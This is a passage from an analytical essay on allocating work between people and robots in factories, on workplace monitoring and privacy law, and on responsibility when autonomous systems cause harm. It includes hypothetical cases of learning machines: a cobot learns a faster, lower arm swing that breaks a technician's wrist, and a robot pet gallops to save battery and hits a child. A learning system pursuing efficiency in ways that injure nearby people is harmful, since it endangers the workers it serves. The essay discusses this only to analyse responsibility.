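The allocation also depends heavily on the chosen costs. The simulation set the reward for success at half the sum of the two requirements, the person's cost at a third of that sum and the robot's at an eighth, with no penalty for failure. Under these settings, the person gets a task only if the software's trust in the person exceeds its trust in the robot by more than 5/12, or about 0.42. With these fractions, the robot therefore gets everything it can do and the person gets the rest, which is the old principle of automating whatever technology allows.

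The software gives the sorting task to the robot, which it predicts will fail, although the person could have done it. The robot can handle the objects but cannot classify them well enough, so trust in the robot is 0. Trust in an unknown person is 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.35. The robot still gets the task because its expected reward is about −0.10, compared with about −0.13 for the person. Adding a penalty for failure of only about a fifth of the reward for success would reverse the decision. Ali and colleagues urge caution about leaving out the penalty where failure could injure or kill someone.

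Assigning a task to the more trustworthy party selects one of them even when neither can do it. In the simulation, most such tasks went to the robot and failed. A factory would also need a minimum standard of trustworthiness, and would stop the line if neither party met it.

### Whether a person will do it

A person's reliability at a task depends on willingness as well as ability. Centeio Jorge, de Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Trust in Mutually Adaptive Human-Machine Teams*, include willingness in a machine's assessment of its human partner. They leave designers to decide how low the machine's trust in a person may fall before it takes the task away, and whether to aim for performance, low risk or the person's satisfaction, which may conflict. They also concede that there is no ground truth for checking such an assessment.

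*Interdependence and trust analysis (ITA)*, a planning method that Centeio Jorge and colleagues developed, also covers whether a party is allowed to do the task. Designers fill in a table that records, for each small task, whether the person and the machine are competent, willing and free of outside obstacles. A kitchen robot may be able to chop potatoes but be allowed to hold a knife only when nobody is nearby. One of five experts in a focus group asked what would follow from giving a function to a person rather than a machine. The table does not show this because it leaves out risk and workload.

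Centeio Jorge's 2026 thesis also reports a trial of allocating work by willingness. In a computer game about a rescue mission, 72 people each worked with two virtual robots in turn. Participants moved slowly and heard a repetitive beep in flooded areas, and their instructions were to spend as little time in the water as possible. One robot assigned them the kinds of area where they had said they were most willing to work. The other gave everyone the same plan, with half of each person's areas flooded. Half the participants could change the plan before starting.

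Among the 64 participants whose willingness varied between tasks, 56% would rather work with the first robot again and 25% with the second. People also made fewer changes to the first robot's plan, an average of 0.4 compared with 1.2 for the second, but they trusted both robots about equally, at around 5 out of 7. Participants who could change the plan finished about 19 seconds sooner, in missions with a five-minute limit. When asked what an allocator should put first, most chose achieving all the goals, with speed second and their own willingness third. They thought willingness would matter more over a year of missions than in a single one.

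Respecting people's wishes was easy in the game because the person and the robot were about equally good at every task. A factory may have only one person who can weld overhead, and that person may hate doing it. The trial suggests that people like having their preferences considered, but it can't show how much performance an employer should give up to accommodate those preferences.

### Allocation as a contract

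*Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (Baber, Waterson and colleagues, 2024) proposes letting team members' trust in one another influence who performs each function. Members rate one another on capability, predictability and integrity (keeping to the team's goals and to moral, legal and ethical limits), and the ratings move up and down a "ladder" as the work proceeds. If teammates give a low rating to the party best suited to a function, the function may go to the next most suitable party. The parties could negotiate the allocation, which would then work as a contract between whoever performs a function and whoever it affects.

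A guided vehicle might move pallets faster than anyone else but pass uncomfortably close to people. Judged on delivery records alone, it would get the job. Under a contract, the people who work in the aisle could insist that it drive more slowly, or that a colleague with a hand truck do the work until the vehicle's behaviour improves. The contract lets those who bear the risk influence the decision, which an expected-cost formula does not.

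However, ratings by teammates measure trust, which may not match trustworthiness. Workers could keep a safe machine out of a job because it looks alarming, or exclude a colleague they merely dislike. A factory would need a way for people to challenge ratings, and evidence other than opinion to settle those challenges.

Baber and colleagues illustrated their idea with four software agents exploring a maze. They scored each agent on each function from 0 (could not perform it) to 3 (could perform it without help). Two agents had the same total of 9, though one of them could not collect the tokens in the maze at all. The total therefore measures how versatile an agent is, but not which function it should have. The combined trust score rose and fell during the missions, as they expected, but they give no figures on whether teams that used it did better.

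### When a record is a poor guide

Allocation by trustworthiness depends on a meaningful record for each task and set of conditions. Suppose the inspection cell had pooled all the machine's trials. The machine's record would be 99 of 105, its expected cost would be 8.5, and it would keep the job in poor light. Splitting the records by lighting solves this problem, but someone may then want to split them by part type and oiliness too. Three levels of light, four types of part and two states of oiliness make 24 combinations, so 100 trials provide about four for each.

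Someone also has to find out which trials succeeded. A missed crack looks like a success until the part breaks, perhaps years later. If 20 housings in 1,000 are cracked, an inspector who passes every one without looking is right 98% of the time and scores higher than both parties in the example. Engineers could address both problems by mixing in housings with known cracks and scoring missed cracks separately from sound parts scrapped by mistake.

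Separate scores are also necessary because the two mistakes have very different costs. Suppose that all the machine's failures are missed cracks, which cost 1,000 each, and all the person's are scrapped sound housings, which cost 10 each. In good light, the machine's expected cost is then about 51 and the person's about 9, so the person gets the job even though both records are unchanged.

People may disagree about these costs. In the original example, the person takes over in poor light only if a failure costs more than about 19. A manager who sees a failure as a warranty claim might put it at 10 and leave the machine in charge, while a passenger in a lift that contains the gear would put it much higher. The formula cannot settle this disagreement, but to use it the company has to write down a number, which the passenger's representatives can then challenge.

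Past performance may also stop predicting the next case, sometimes because of the allocation itself. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* models people whose stress builds up with workload and worsens their performance. An allocator that sends every doubtful housing to the best inspector may therefore wear that inspector out. Centeio Jorge and colleagues note that a machine's failures can also make people less willing to collaborate. A person's record from when the machine worked well may then overstate how well they will perform when it breaks down.

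Finally, handing over control has to be safe. In poor light, the person's expected cost is 25.4 lower per housing than the machine's. If a handover has an expected cost of 100, because the confusion leads to one failure on average, the change is worth making only if the poor light lasts for at least four housings. It would not be worth making for a flickering lamp. For a driverless train, a single failure during the handover could do more harm than the change would ever prevent.

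These problems are worst in critical events, where Rajaonah and Sarraipa hoped the method would be useful. Such events are rare, so neither party has much of a record in them, and a handover is most dangerous when many things are happening at once. Drills and simulators can provide some trials. An allocator could also use direct evidence of a party's condition, such as a sensor's self-test, instead of counting outcomes. For the worst emergencies, it may be better to decide the allocation beforehand and rehearse it.

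### The party that is not chosen

Once the person takes over in poor light, the machine gets no more trials there, so it cannot make the 11 correct inspections in a row that it would need to get the job back. If its two early failures were bad luck, the allocator will have no data to show it. Ali and colleagues recognise this problem in their own method. If a person fails an easy task early on, the software may set its estimate of that person too low and assign later tasks elsewhere, leaving no new results to correct the estimate.

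The allocator makes the opposite error about the person in good light. There, even a person who never made a mistake would cost 8 per housing, more than the machine's 6.9, so the machine does all the work. The estimate for the person stays at 0.885 while their skill fades. When the lamp fails a year later, the allocator gives the job to someone who has hardly inspected a housing in that time. Trentesaux and Caillaud include a related requirement in their table of ethical stakes: a monitoring system should consider the risk of people losing their skills or relying on it too much.

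One solution is to give the less reliable party some of the work anyway. If the person inspects every twentieth housing in good light, the average expected cost rises by about 0.63 per housing, or 9%. On a shift of 1,000 housings, this provides practice and evidence from 50 inspections. The increase is modest, but the company does not bear it alone, because some of the extra failures may reach customers who never agreed to take part.

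Shadow trials avoid this. The machine can inspect housings in poor light alongside the person, without its verdict counting, at a cost of only 2 each. But the engineers must know which housings were actually cracked. If they treat the person's verdict as the truth, they will mark the machine wrong whenever it spots a crack that the person missed. Shadow trials also suit judgements better than physical work, because the person and the machine cannot both lift the same casting.

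Old evidence should also count for less. If the software counted last year's trials at a quarter of their weight, the person's record would shrink to 11.25 of 12.5 and the estimate would fall from 0.885 to about 0.845. That estimate may still be too high for someone who has not practised for a year, but a supervisor could at least see from the smaller record that a fresh test was due.

### Newcomers

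A new inspector with no record starts at 0.5 and has an expected cost of 58, which is worse than the machine in poor light, even though the machine got two out of five wrong. A single correct inspection would put the newcomer ahead of the machine, and seven in a row would put them ahead of the experienced colleague. But an allocator that always picks the lowest expected cost would never assign the newcomer a first inspection.

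The method of Ali and colleagues can be harsher. When a task requires an ability at a middling level of 0.5, the software sets trust in an unknown person at 0.5, and it multiplies these values across abilities. If the task requires five such abilities, trust in that person is about 3%, however good their qualifications are.

A new copy of an inspection system can begin with the record of every other copy, if the software and conditions are the same, while each new worker starts without a record. Over time, a rule that seems to treat people and machines alike could fill a factory with machines only because their records are easier to transfer.

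The company could initially judge newcomers by the average record of people with the same training, which is fair if the training predicts performance. Using the average for their age group or for workers sent by the same agency would be unfair, even if it also predicted performance, because newcomers would be penalised for other people's mistakes. The company could also reserve some low-risk work for learners and have a colleague check it. Trentesaux and Caillaud think a supervisor should be responsible for deciding whether an autonomous cobot may work with a young or novice operator, a decision that concerns the learner's safety as much as output.

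Experienced workers can suffer too. If the allocator sends the housings that are hardest to judge to its best inspector, that inspector will make more mistakes than a colleague who sees only easy ones. Describing how demanding each task is, as Ali and colleagues do, can correct for this if somebody has measured those demands properly.

### Who may overrule the allocator

In the simulation by Ali and colleagues, the robot allocates tasks between itself and a person. It estimates the person's abilities from their results but treats its own as known, so the method does not correct any overestimate of the robot's abilities. Separate software could instead allocate the tasks and estimate both parties' abilities from their results.

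Letting a machine make the first allocation spares people from having to manage the work as well as do it. Ali and colleagues cite an experiment by Roncone, Mangin and Scassellati (2017) in which teams finished 10% sooner when a robot allocated the tasks than when a person did. But in Centeio Jorge's trial, people who could change the robot's plan finished sooner than those who could not. These results are compatible, since a machine could propose an allocation and a person could amend it. People also know things that no record contains, such as that a motor has started to sound odd.

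People should have more freedom to refuse a function than to take one over. A worker who refuses to lift a casting may delay the line, while one who takes over from a machine that does the job better may put somebody else at risk. It would be reasonable to let anyone refuse a task they think unsafe, but to let people take over a dangerous function only if they are trained for it and ready. Refusals must not count as failures in the worker's record, or people will accept tasks they know they can't do safely.

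Ali and colleagues suggest that a person and a robot who disagree about an allocation could negotiate until they agree. This might work when planning a shift, but there is no time for it in a fire, so designers have to decide in advance whose choice applies during a disagreement.

People may also overrule or accept an allocator's decisions for the wrong reasons. According to *Psychological Effects of the Allocation Process in Human–Robot Interaction*, it is unclear whether people separate their trust in a robot from their trust in the system that allocates the tasks. If they do not, someone might reject a sound allocation because a clumsy cobot annoys them, or accept a bad one because they like the cobot.

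Some decisions should not go to the most reliable party, because people disagree about what would count as success. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) proposes varying a robot's autonomy so that people can take responsibility in situations that require value judgements. One example is deciding whether to close a fire door when closing it will save ten workers but trap one. A machine may have an excellent record of predicting how smoke spreads, and the person in charge should look at its prediction, but no record of past successes could establish that the machine should decide whether to close the door.

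## Monitoring, skill and dignity of the people who work with these systems

A plant cannot guide its workers out of a fire unless its software can locate them, and a cobot cannot slow down for a tired operator unless it has some measure of tiredness. Trentesaux and Karnouskos call this a "paradoxical situation", because a system needs detailed monitoring to behave ethically, but that monitoring puts other ethical aims at risk, for example by making it possible to spy on where workers are. They think detailed data collection may be acceptable in a critical industrial environment, but not everywhere, and perhaps not in a smart city.

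In a factory, the sensor readings that let a guided vehicle stop for a worker also show how long she spent in the toilet and whether she talked to the union representative on the way back.

### Protection and discipline from the same data

Monitoring is easiest to defend when a danger is serious and colleagues may not notice it. Trentesaux and Karnouskos would have a system alert managers when a worker's body temperature rises above 39 °C, which could save someone with heatstroke in a foundry. They would also have it alert a security guard when at least two workers shout, run or fight. Data can also protect workers from their employer. A packer with a damaged shoulder has a stronger claim if the plant's own records show 14 lifts a minute.

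The case against monitoring is that nobody can be sure the data will be used only for these purposes. Trentesaux and Caillaud warn that someone could use well-being sensors to maximise profits, or even to justify political or religious positions. *Design and Use of Human Operator Digital Twins in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* raises the same problem for simulations of individual workers, giving an example of an apparently beneficial process that others use to cause harm. A simulation that predicts when an operator's back will tire could help a supervisor schedule breaks, but it could also help a manager decide whose contract not to renew.

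In Amazon's French warehouses, software used data from workers' handheld scanners to flag any item scanned less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one. It also recorded interruptions of one to ten minutes, and longer ones separately. In December 2023 the French data protection authority, CNIL, judged the monitoring excessive and fined the company €32 million. Amazon contested the decision and said that such systems were standard in the industry and necessary for safety, quality and efficiency. Both sides could have a point, since a worker who scans too fast may be about to drop something, but managers can also use scan times to identify slow workers.

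Errors also matter more when the data has consequences for the worker. A sensor might detect 90% of tired workers but wrongly flag 10% of rested ones. If five workers in 100 are tired, it will correctly flag 4.5 on average and wrongly flag 9.5, so about two alerts in three will be wrong. This hardly matters if an alert only slows the cobot for a minute. If each alert goes into a personnel file, the company will build up records of fatigue for workers who were rested at the time.

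A meta-analysis of 70 samples by Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) found no relationship between electronic monitoring at work and performance (r = −0.01). Monitored workers were slightly more stressed (r = 0.11) and slightly less satisfied (r = −0.10). A correlation of 0.11 accounts for only about 1% of the variation in stress, so monitoring as such is not a major source of distress. But a company that monitors workers to improve their performance needs some benefit to justify even a small harm, and on average these studies do not show one.

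### Purpose limits, local processing and consent

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires employers to collect personal data for specified purposes and not to use it later in incompatible ways. How well this protects workers depends largely on how narrowly the employer defines the purpose. "Safety" could cover almost anything, whereas "guiding people to an exit during an alarm" requires only their current positions. Software for guiding people to exits could overwrite each position after a minute and save the last minute only if an alarm sounds. Investigators would still have that record after a fire, but managers could not look up when people took breaks the week before. Deleting the data is more reliable than promising not to look at it, because a new manager may not keep the promise.

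Another safeguard is to process data on the device that collects it. Trentesaux and Karnouskos call for privacy-preserving methods but do not specify any. For example, a wristband that measures fatigue could analyse the wearer's heart rate itself and send the cobot only an instruction to slow down, so the company would never hold the heart-rate data. The company might still learn about operators' fatigue from the cobot's log, which could show that it slowed down six times for one operator and once for another. The designers would have to keep the log from identifying operators, or delete it.

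Consent is a weak safeguard for workers who are monitored. It is valid under the GDPR only if people give it freely, and a worker on a temporary contract may reasonably fear that refusing a monitoring wristband will count against her. In its 2020 guidelines on consent, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, concluded that employers should not rely on consent for most processing of workers' data. Employers usually need another legal basis, such as a legal duty or a legitimate interest that outweighs the intrusion.

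Individual consent also works poorly when the danger is shared. If one worker refuses a location tag, plant managers cannot tell rescuers whether he is still inside, and a firefighter may go in to look for him. Collective agreement suits such cases better. German companies that have a works council, a body elected to represent employees, need its agreement before introducing technology to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The council can bargain over who sees the data and how long the company keeps it, and an employer cannot easily punish it for refusing. But a majority can still accept a system that burdens a few people most, such as those with an illness that the sensors reveal.

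The software tool from the ETHICS40 project may help companies identify these problems. According to *Projet ETHICS 4.0*, a project page from the French university UPHF, researchers are developing the tool with the bearing manufacturer NTN-SNR until 2027, and it should let manufacturers include ethical risks in how they manage industrial performance. This approach is practical, but the managers responsible for performance also have the most reason to want the data.

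### Operator 4.0 and symbiosis

Some engineers want to bring machines much closer to workers, and use the term "Operator 4.0" for a worker whose abilities machines extend when necessary. In the earlier generations, Operator 1.0 worked by hand with simple tools, Operator 2.0 used computer-controlled machine tools, and Operator 3.0 worked alongside robots. An exoskeleton (a powered frame worn on the body) might help Operator 4.0 lift, a sensor might turn a bearing's vibration into a sound the worker can hear, and augmented-reality glasses might show the next step of an assembly.

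The system is meant to adjust how much help it gives, with detailed instructions for a novice and few for an expert. To do this, it has to assess the worker continually, for instance with software that infers fatigue from physiological measurements. An exoskeleton that adapts to its wearer has to measure the wearer's body, so the conflict between protection and surveillance is built into the equipment.

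*Value-oriented and ethical technology engineering in Industry 5.0* (2020) argues that this way of thinking about operators necessarily builds human values into the technology. For example, if the glasses show only an arrow pointing to the next bolt, the worker can finish the job without understanding it. Also showing why that bolt comes first may slow the worker down today but help them manage without the glasses next year. In choosing between these designs, the designer decides how much the worker's learning is worth.

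Advocates of Operator 4.0 often describe the goal as human-machine symbiosis, a term from biology for a close, long-term relationship between different species. In *Are Rider-Horse or Centaurs intelligent Human Systems Integration?*, Flemisch and Baltzer (2022) point out that engineers mostly use the term only for relationships that benefit both partners. In biology, it also covers relationships that benefit one partner without affecting the other, or that harm one of them, as a parasite does. A relationship can also begin well and turn parasitic, and they mention smartphones that exploit their users' data as a possible example.

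Flemisch and Baltzer also separate reversible from non-reversible symbiosis. A rider can get off a horse and walk, but the human half of a centaur cannot leave the horse half. People's dependence on clothes became non-reversible as they lost their fur. Dependence on satellite navigation is only partly reversible, because drivers who overuse it may lose some of their ability to find their own way. Losing a skill can be harmless, as it was for most people who no longer needed to ride, but it is dangerous if the technology that replaced it may fail when someone depends on it.

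Whether a symbiosis is reversible depends on the job as well as on the person. A worker can take off an exoskeleton at the end of the shift, and their body is unchanged. But if a factory responded to the exoskeleton by replacing 10-kilogram parts with 20-kilogram ones, nobody could do the job without the machine.

The comparison of worker and machine to biological symbiosis also leaves out the employer, who owns the machine and sets the pace. If an exoskeleton lets someone lift 30% more parts a day for the same wage, the machine gains nothing and the employer gains most.

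*Ethical risks of human-machine symbiosis in industry 4.0* (Pacaux-Lemoine and Trentesaux, 2019) analyses every kind of interaction between the person and the machine to identify such ethical risks and then remove or reduce them. It uses the approach that separates know-how from know-how-to-cooperate, and applies it to three cases from HUMANISM, a French research project on flexible production. Analysing interactions is more useful than asking whether symbiosis is good or bad in general. For the glasses, a designer would ask separately who notices that a part is missing, who decides what to do about it, and whether the worker can correct the instructions. This analysis might still miss the wage, however, since neither the worker nor the machine sets it.

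### Pace and stress

Machines can take over the heavy part of a job and leave the worker with faster, more repetitive work. Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2025), in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, compared injuries at Amazon warehouses with and without robots. In the robotic warehouses, mobile robots carry shelves to workers, who stand in one place to pick or store items instead of walking the aisles. They found about 40% fewer severe injuries in the robotic warehouses, but 77% more minor ones. This may be because robots spare people some dangerous work while making them reach, twist and lift more often.

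The study is observational and covers a single company, which might have put its robots in warehouses that differed in other ways. Its two main results also make a simple verdict difficult. A worker spared a crushed foot is clearly better off, but is probably not the same worker who now has a sore wrist, so the robots have shifted some risk from some workers to others as well as reducing it.

The pace of work depends on the company's decisions as well as on the robots. In December 2024, the majority staff of the US Senate committee responsible for labour reported that an internal Amazon study, Project Soteria, had found a link between pace and injuries, and that the company had not adopted the study's recommendations. Amazon replied that a later internal review had found the analysis invalid. If the link is real, a company could keep the robots and reduce injuries by asking workers to handle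 fewer items an hour.

Evidence on mental health is less consistent. In *Industrial robots, Workers' safety, and health*, Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2022) compared American regions with different exposure to industrial robots. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure was associated with about 1.2 fewer injuries a year per 100 workers, but also more mental health problems and more deaths related to drugs or alcohol. In Germany, where they followed individuals over time, greater exposure was associated with less physically demanding work and less disability, and they found no significant effect on mental health.

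The American deaths may not be caused by working beside robots, since regional figures include people who lost their jobs or feared losing them. Germany's job protection and health insurance may explain part of the difference. The German result is more encouraging for companies because it suggests that robots can bring physical benefits without psychological harm.

### Gaining and losing skill

When a machine helps with a judgement, people may become worse at making it alone. Some of the best field evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, before and after the centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% in the three months after.

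That is a fall of about a fifth among 19 experienced doctors, and it happened much faster than the gradual loss of skill over years that worried Bainbridge. But the researchers did not assign patients at random, so the two groups may have differed, and doctors may also have been busier in the second period. The result is a good reason for factories to test inspectors occasionally without their software, but it can't reliably predict how much skill they will lose.

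The philosopher Bernard Stiegler called the loss of people's know-how to a system "proletarianization." An interviewee on I'MTech, a French science and technology site, applies the idea to managers and designers as well as workers, and mentions the computer trading programs involved in the 2008 financial crisis. A production planner who approves whatever schedule the software proposes may be losing as much skill as an inspector on the factory floor.

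Automation can also add skills. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) used German employment records from 1994 to 2014 and found that workers already employed in industries that adopted robots tended to stay with their employers, often by taking on new tasks in the same plant. A welder who learns to program and maintain a welding robot loses practice at welding but gains a skill that may pay better. This depends on the employer keeping and training the welder, which is more likely where dismissal is expensive. Young people whom the plant would otherwise have hired to weld do not benefit.

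### Control over one's own work

*Robots, meaning, and self-determination* (Nikolova, Cnossen and Nikolaev, 2024) combines surveys of workers in 20 European countries with data on robots in their industries. A doubling of robots was associated with a decline of about 1% in workers' autonomy and 0.9% in how meaningful they found their work. These effects are small, but they are averages across whole industries, where many people never work with a robot, so the effect on those who do could be larger.

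Machines that give orders may affect workers' control over their work more directly than machines that lift things. The French policy report AI for Humanity gives the example of large retail warehouses, where automation may make the work easier but may also leave employees doing nothing except following a machine's orders. The report therefore argues that companies' individual choices can produce poor results overall, and calls for people and machines to complement each other in a way that enables workers.

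Bai, Dai and colleagues (2022) ran a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba with warehouse workers who collected products from lists. For 15 days, half of the workers received their lists from a machine that appeared to use an algorithm, and the others received them from a human distributor. Although the researchers used the same rule to assign the lists in both groups, workers considered the machine's assignments fairer by about one standard deviation, and those who received them picked about 16% to 18% more efficiently.

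One plausible explanation is that workers can suspect a supervisor of giving the easy lists to friends. Those with the machine had no more control than the others, but they may have felt less exposed to favouritism. The experiment is strong evidence against the idea that workers always resent orders from a machine. It is also a reason for caution, because believing the machine was fairer raised workers' output even though the rule was the same, and an unfair rule might also have seemed fair because a machine applied it.

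Neither group could choose its own lists. Pacaux-Lemoine, Sallak and colleagues (2022), in *Introduction to the special section humans and industry 4.0*, describe an online experiment by Tausch that let some participants make this kind of choice. Participants imagined working in a plant that made lollipops in eight steps. Depending on the group, the organisation, a robot or the worker divided the tasks between worker and robot. People who made the decision themselves found more meaning in the activity and were more satisfied. This is much weaker evidence than the Alibaba experiment, because participants only imagined the job and did not have to live with a poor choice. The two results are compatible, however, since people may prefer a machine's decision to a supervisor's, and their own decision to either.

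Some decisions leave no time for choice. Pacaux-Lemoine and colleagues observe that the ethical controller in the simulated evacuations had the authority and did not negotiate. That is defensible for a few minutes in a burning building, but it would be an unpleasant way to spend every working day. A company that justifies a system by its use in emergencies should not leave it in charge of routine matters such as breaks.

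### Who gains and who bears the cost

In 2016 the European Parliament's panel on science and technology published *Ethical Aspects of Cyber-Physical Systems*, a foresight study looking ahead as far as 2050. It covered seven areas, including manufacturing and transport, and raised the concern that people would lose jobs to machines. The study gave no numbers that can now be checked. Ten years on, its concern about jobs looks justified for some workers, but not for employment as a whole. The share of people aged 20 to 64 in work in the EU rose from about 70% in 2016 to almost 76% in 2024, while factories were installing robots quickly. Because many other things affect employment, the rise does not show that robots created jobs, only that they did not cause a general collapse in employment.

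More direct evidence shows that the losses from robots vary by place and by worker. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) compared American local labour markets from 1990 to 2007 and estimated that one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. In Germany, Dauth and colleagues found that new jobs in services offset the losses in manufacturing, and that the burden fell mainly on young people entering the labour market. In Dutch firms, Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2023) found that workers whose tasks the robots took over lost out, while their colleagues in other jobs gained.

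Total employment is not enough to judge whether automation has been fair to people. If a plant replaces ten packers with robots and ten technicians find work elsewhere, the total is unchanged, but the packers have lost their jobs while the technicians, the owners and perhaps the customers have gained. The gain could pay for retraining or compensation, but that depends on the employer, the union and the state.

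### Emotion recognition and automated decisions in law

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers inferences from biometric data, such as a face, voice or heartbeat. The act's explanatory text counts anger, sadness and satisfaction as emotions, but not physical states such as pain and fatigue. Software may also detect an obvious expression or a raised voice if it does not infer an emotion from it.

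The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 interpret the exception narrowly. They would not allow an employer to use it for general monitoring of stress, or for detecting burnout. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but they give some idea of how the law would treat the ethical behaviours that researchers have proposed:

| What the system does | What it detects | Likely position under Article 5 |
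|---|---|---|
| Eases the work of a tired operator | Fatigue | Outside the ban |
| Reports a body temperature above 39 °C | Fever | Outside the ban, but the GDPR has stricter rules for health data |
| Alerts a guard when workers shout or fight | Loud voices and movement | Outside the ban, unless the software infers anger |
| Learns to limit an operator's stress | Stress, from heart rate or voice | Probably banned if it monitors stress generally |

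Trentesaux and Caillaud propose the last behaviour, that a machine should limit its operator's fatigue and stress as far as possible. The law probably allows a machine to detect fatigue but not stress, although the same wristband could measure both. A supplier might be tempted to sell a stress detector as a fatigue detector, so an inspector would have to examine what the software had learned to recognise. A designer can avoid the problem by reducing the usual causes of stress, such as an excessive pace, without measuring anyone's emotions.

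Article 22 of the GDPR also gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as decisions necessary for a contract, but the person can then usually demand human intervention and contest the result. Cutting an inspector's pay or dismissing her because of a reliability score would count as a significant effect, while sending her the next housing to inspect would hardly count.

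An employer does not necessarily avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having a manager sign the decision. In the 2023 SCHUFA case on credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if somebody else relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, if a manager always dismisses the three workers with the lowest scores, producing those scores may count as an automated decision even though the manager signs the dismissals.

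The AI Act's high-risk category also includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers. Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, employers will have to inform workers and their representatives before using one. People who work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders, will have stronger protection under a 2024 directive that EU countries must put into national law by December 2026. It prohibits platforms from processing data about workers' emotional or psychological state, and requires a human to make any decision to suspend or dismiss them. The directive does not cover warehouse employees who do similar work under similar software, unless a platform organises that work.

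A California law that took effect in 2022 regulates the pace of work directly. Large warehouse employers must tell workers in writing what quotas they have to meet, and cannot enforce a quota that prevents them from taking rest breaks or using the toilet. Such a law applies however the employer collected the data, and whether a person or a machine set the quota. It would therefore protect a worker whose cobot never slowed down, even if the wristband used to monitor the worker complied with every privacy rule.

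## Who is responsible when an autonomous system causes harm

Suppose a cobot moves castings between two benches and its software keeps learning while it works. One night the software learns that a low, wide swing of the arm saves a second per casting. The next morning, a technician is kneeling beside the cobot to replace a part when the arm swings low and breaks her wrist against a steel frame. The arm stays within its speed limit, so the safety filter does not stop it. The operator, who supervises six machines from one screen, is busy with a jam at another machine.

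Causal responsibility for the injury belongs to everything that helped bring it about, including the arm, the software, the production manager's decision to let the cobot learn during working hours, and even the jam, which nobody would blame. Moral responsibility belongs only to people whom others can fairly blame or ask for an explanation. Legal responsibility depends on the legal system, which may make a manufacturer pay for an injury even if nobody at the company did anything wrong.

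*Using Task Descriptions with Explicit Representation of Allocation of Functions* (Bouzekri, Canny and colleagues, 2019) defines authority as what someone is "allowed to do or not to do", a definition taken from earlier research. In the factory, the software has authority to choose the arm's path, the operator can stop any of the six machines, and the production manager can turn the learning off. Each has this authority whether or not anything goes wrong. After the accident, people will probably ask why the operator didn't press the stop button, but they may not think to ask about the manager, who wasn't nearby.

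### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that when a learning machine causes harm, there may be nobody who is justly responsible. His argument, which covers moral and legal responsibility together, has these steps:

1. People are justly responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose among suitable alternatives.
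2. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator by specifying what the machine will do. The operator answers for a machine that works as specified, and the manufacturer for one that does not.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules as it works, so no manual can specify what it will do.
4. Better engineering cannot remove all its errors, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to try things that may not work.
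5. A supervisor cannot always restore control, because the machine may be too fast or have more information than the supervisor.
6. Nobody therefore has enough control over some of what the machine does, and nobody is justly responsible for it.

If a candle burns normally and sets fire to a house, the person who lit it is responsible, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias's example of a learning machine is a robot pet that discovers it can save its battery by galloping, then runs into a small child. The manufacturer did not program it to gallop, and the child's parents had no reason to expect it to.

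Matthias adds that society cannot do without learning machines, so it will have to change its moral practices and laws. His premise is much less plausible for a cobot than for his examples of planetary exploration and medical diagnosis, because the factory could freeze the software after installation and accept a slightly slower cobot.

The third step is also weaker than it looks. Nobody could have predicted that particular swing of the arm, but the manager and the manufacturer could have predicted that a cobot free to learn new paths might learn one through a space where people sometimes kneel. Matthias dismisses such general knowledge because a statistic cannot guarantee that a machine won't err. But people rarely have such a guarantee. A driver who speeds past a school doesn't know that a child will step into the road, yet others rightly blame the driver for taking the risk.

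The engineers could also have limited the arm to a fixed region, whatever its software learned, so learning does not remove every kind of control. Matthias's argument therefore applies only to harms that careful people could neither have foreseen in general terms nor prevented with a fixed limit. Some harms will meet both conditions, but the technician's broken wrist probably doesn't.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that Matthias described only one gap, in culpability, and that there are at least three others. Even if everyone agreed that nobody was to blame, the technician might want to know why the arm had swung so low. If nobody could tell her, there would be a gap in moral accountability, which is people's duty to explain their actions to one another. A gap in public accountability arises when a public body cannot explain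 a decision to citizens, as might happen if a transport authority ran a driverless train that it did not understand. Engineers who think only about how fast a cobot works may be unaware of their duty to prevent harm, or unable to fulfil it. This is a gap in active responsibility, and it exists before anyone is hurt.

These gaps need different remedies. A log of the cobot's decisions could help someone explain the accident to the technician, but it would not make anyone culpable. An insurance fund could pay for her treatment even if no one explained the accident.

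### Responsibility for switching the machine on

One reply to Matthias is that somebody chose to use the machine. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that the person who activates a system still satisfies the control condition, because they could have chosen not to. AIhub, a website about AI research, carries a similar argument that talk of "autonomous behavior" hides human choices about what a system may do, how to train it and where to use it.

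This reply is right that earlier decisions matter, but it also matters which one counts as pressing the start button. The operator may have pressed an actual start button that morning, but had little choice because it was part of the job. The production manager's decision to turn on the system's learning is a much better candidate.

Moral responsibility also requires more than control over whether a machine runs. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) lists three conditions: the person controlled their own action, the action caused the outcome, and the person believed that they could have avoided responsibility by acting differently. The manager meets the first condition and probably the second. But if the manufacturer had assured the manager that the arm could never leave its usual path, the manager might have seen no reason to act differently. Blame would then shift towards the manufacturer.

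Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would hold the manager of a car company culpable for putting a vehicle on the road while knowing that nobody could sufficiently predict its behaviour. This seems fair, and it means that admitting a machine is unpredictable can count against the person who deploys it.

### Accepting that nobody is to blame

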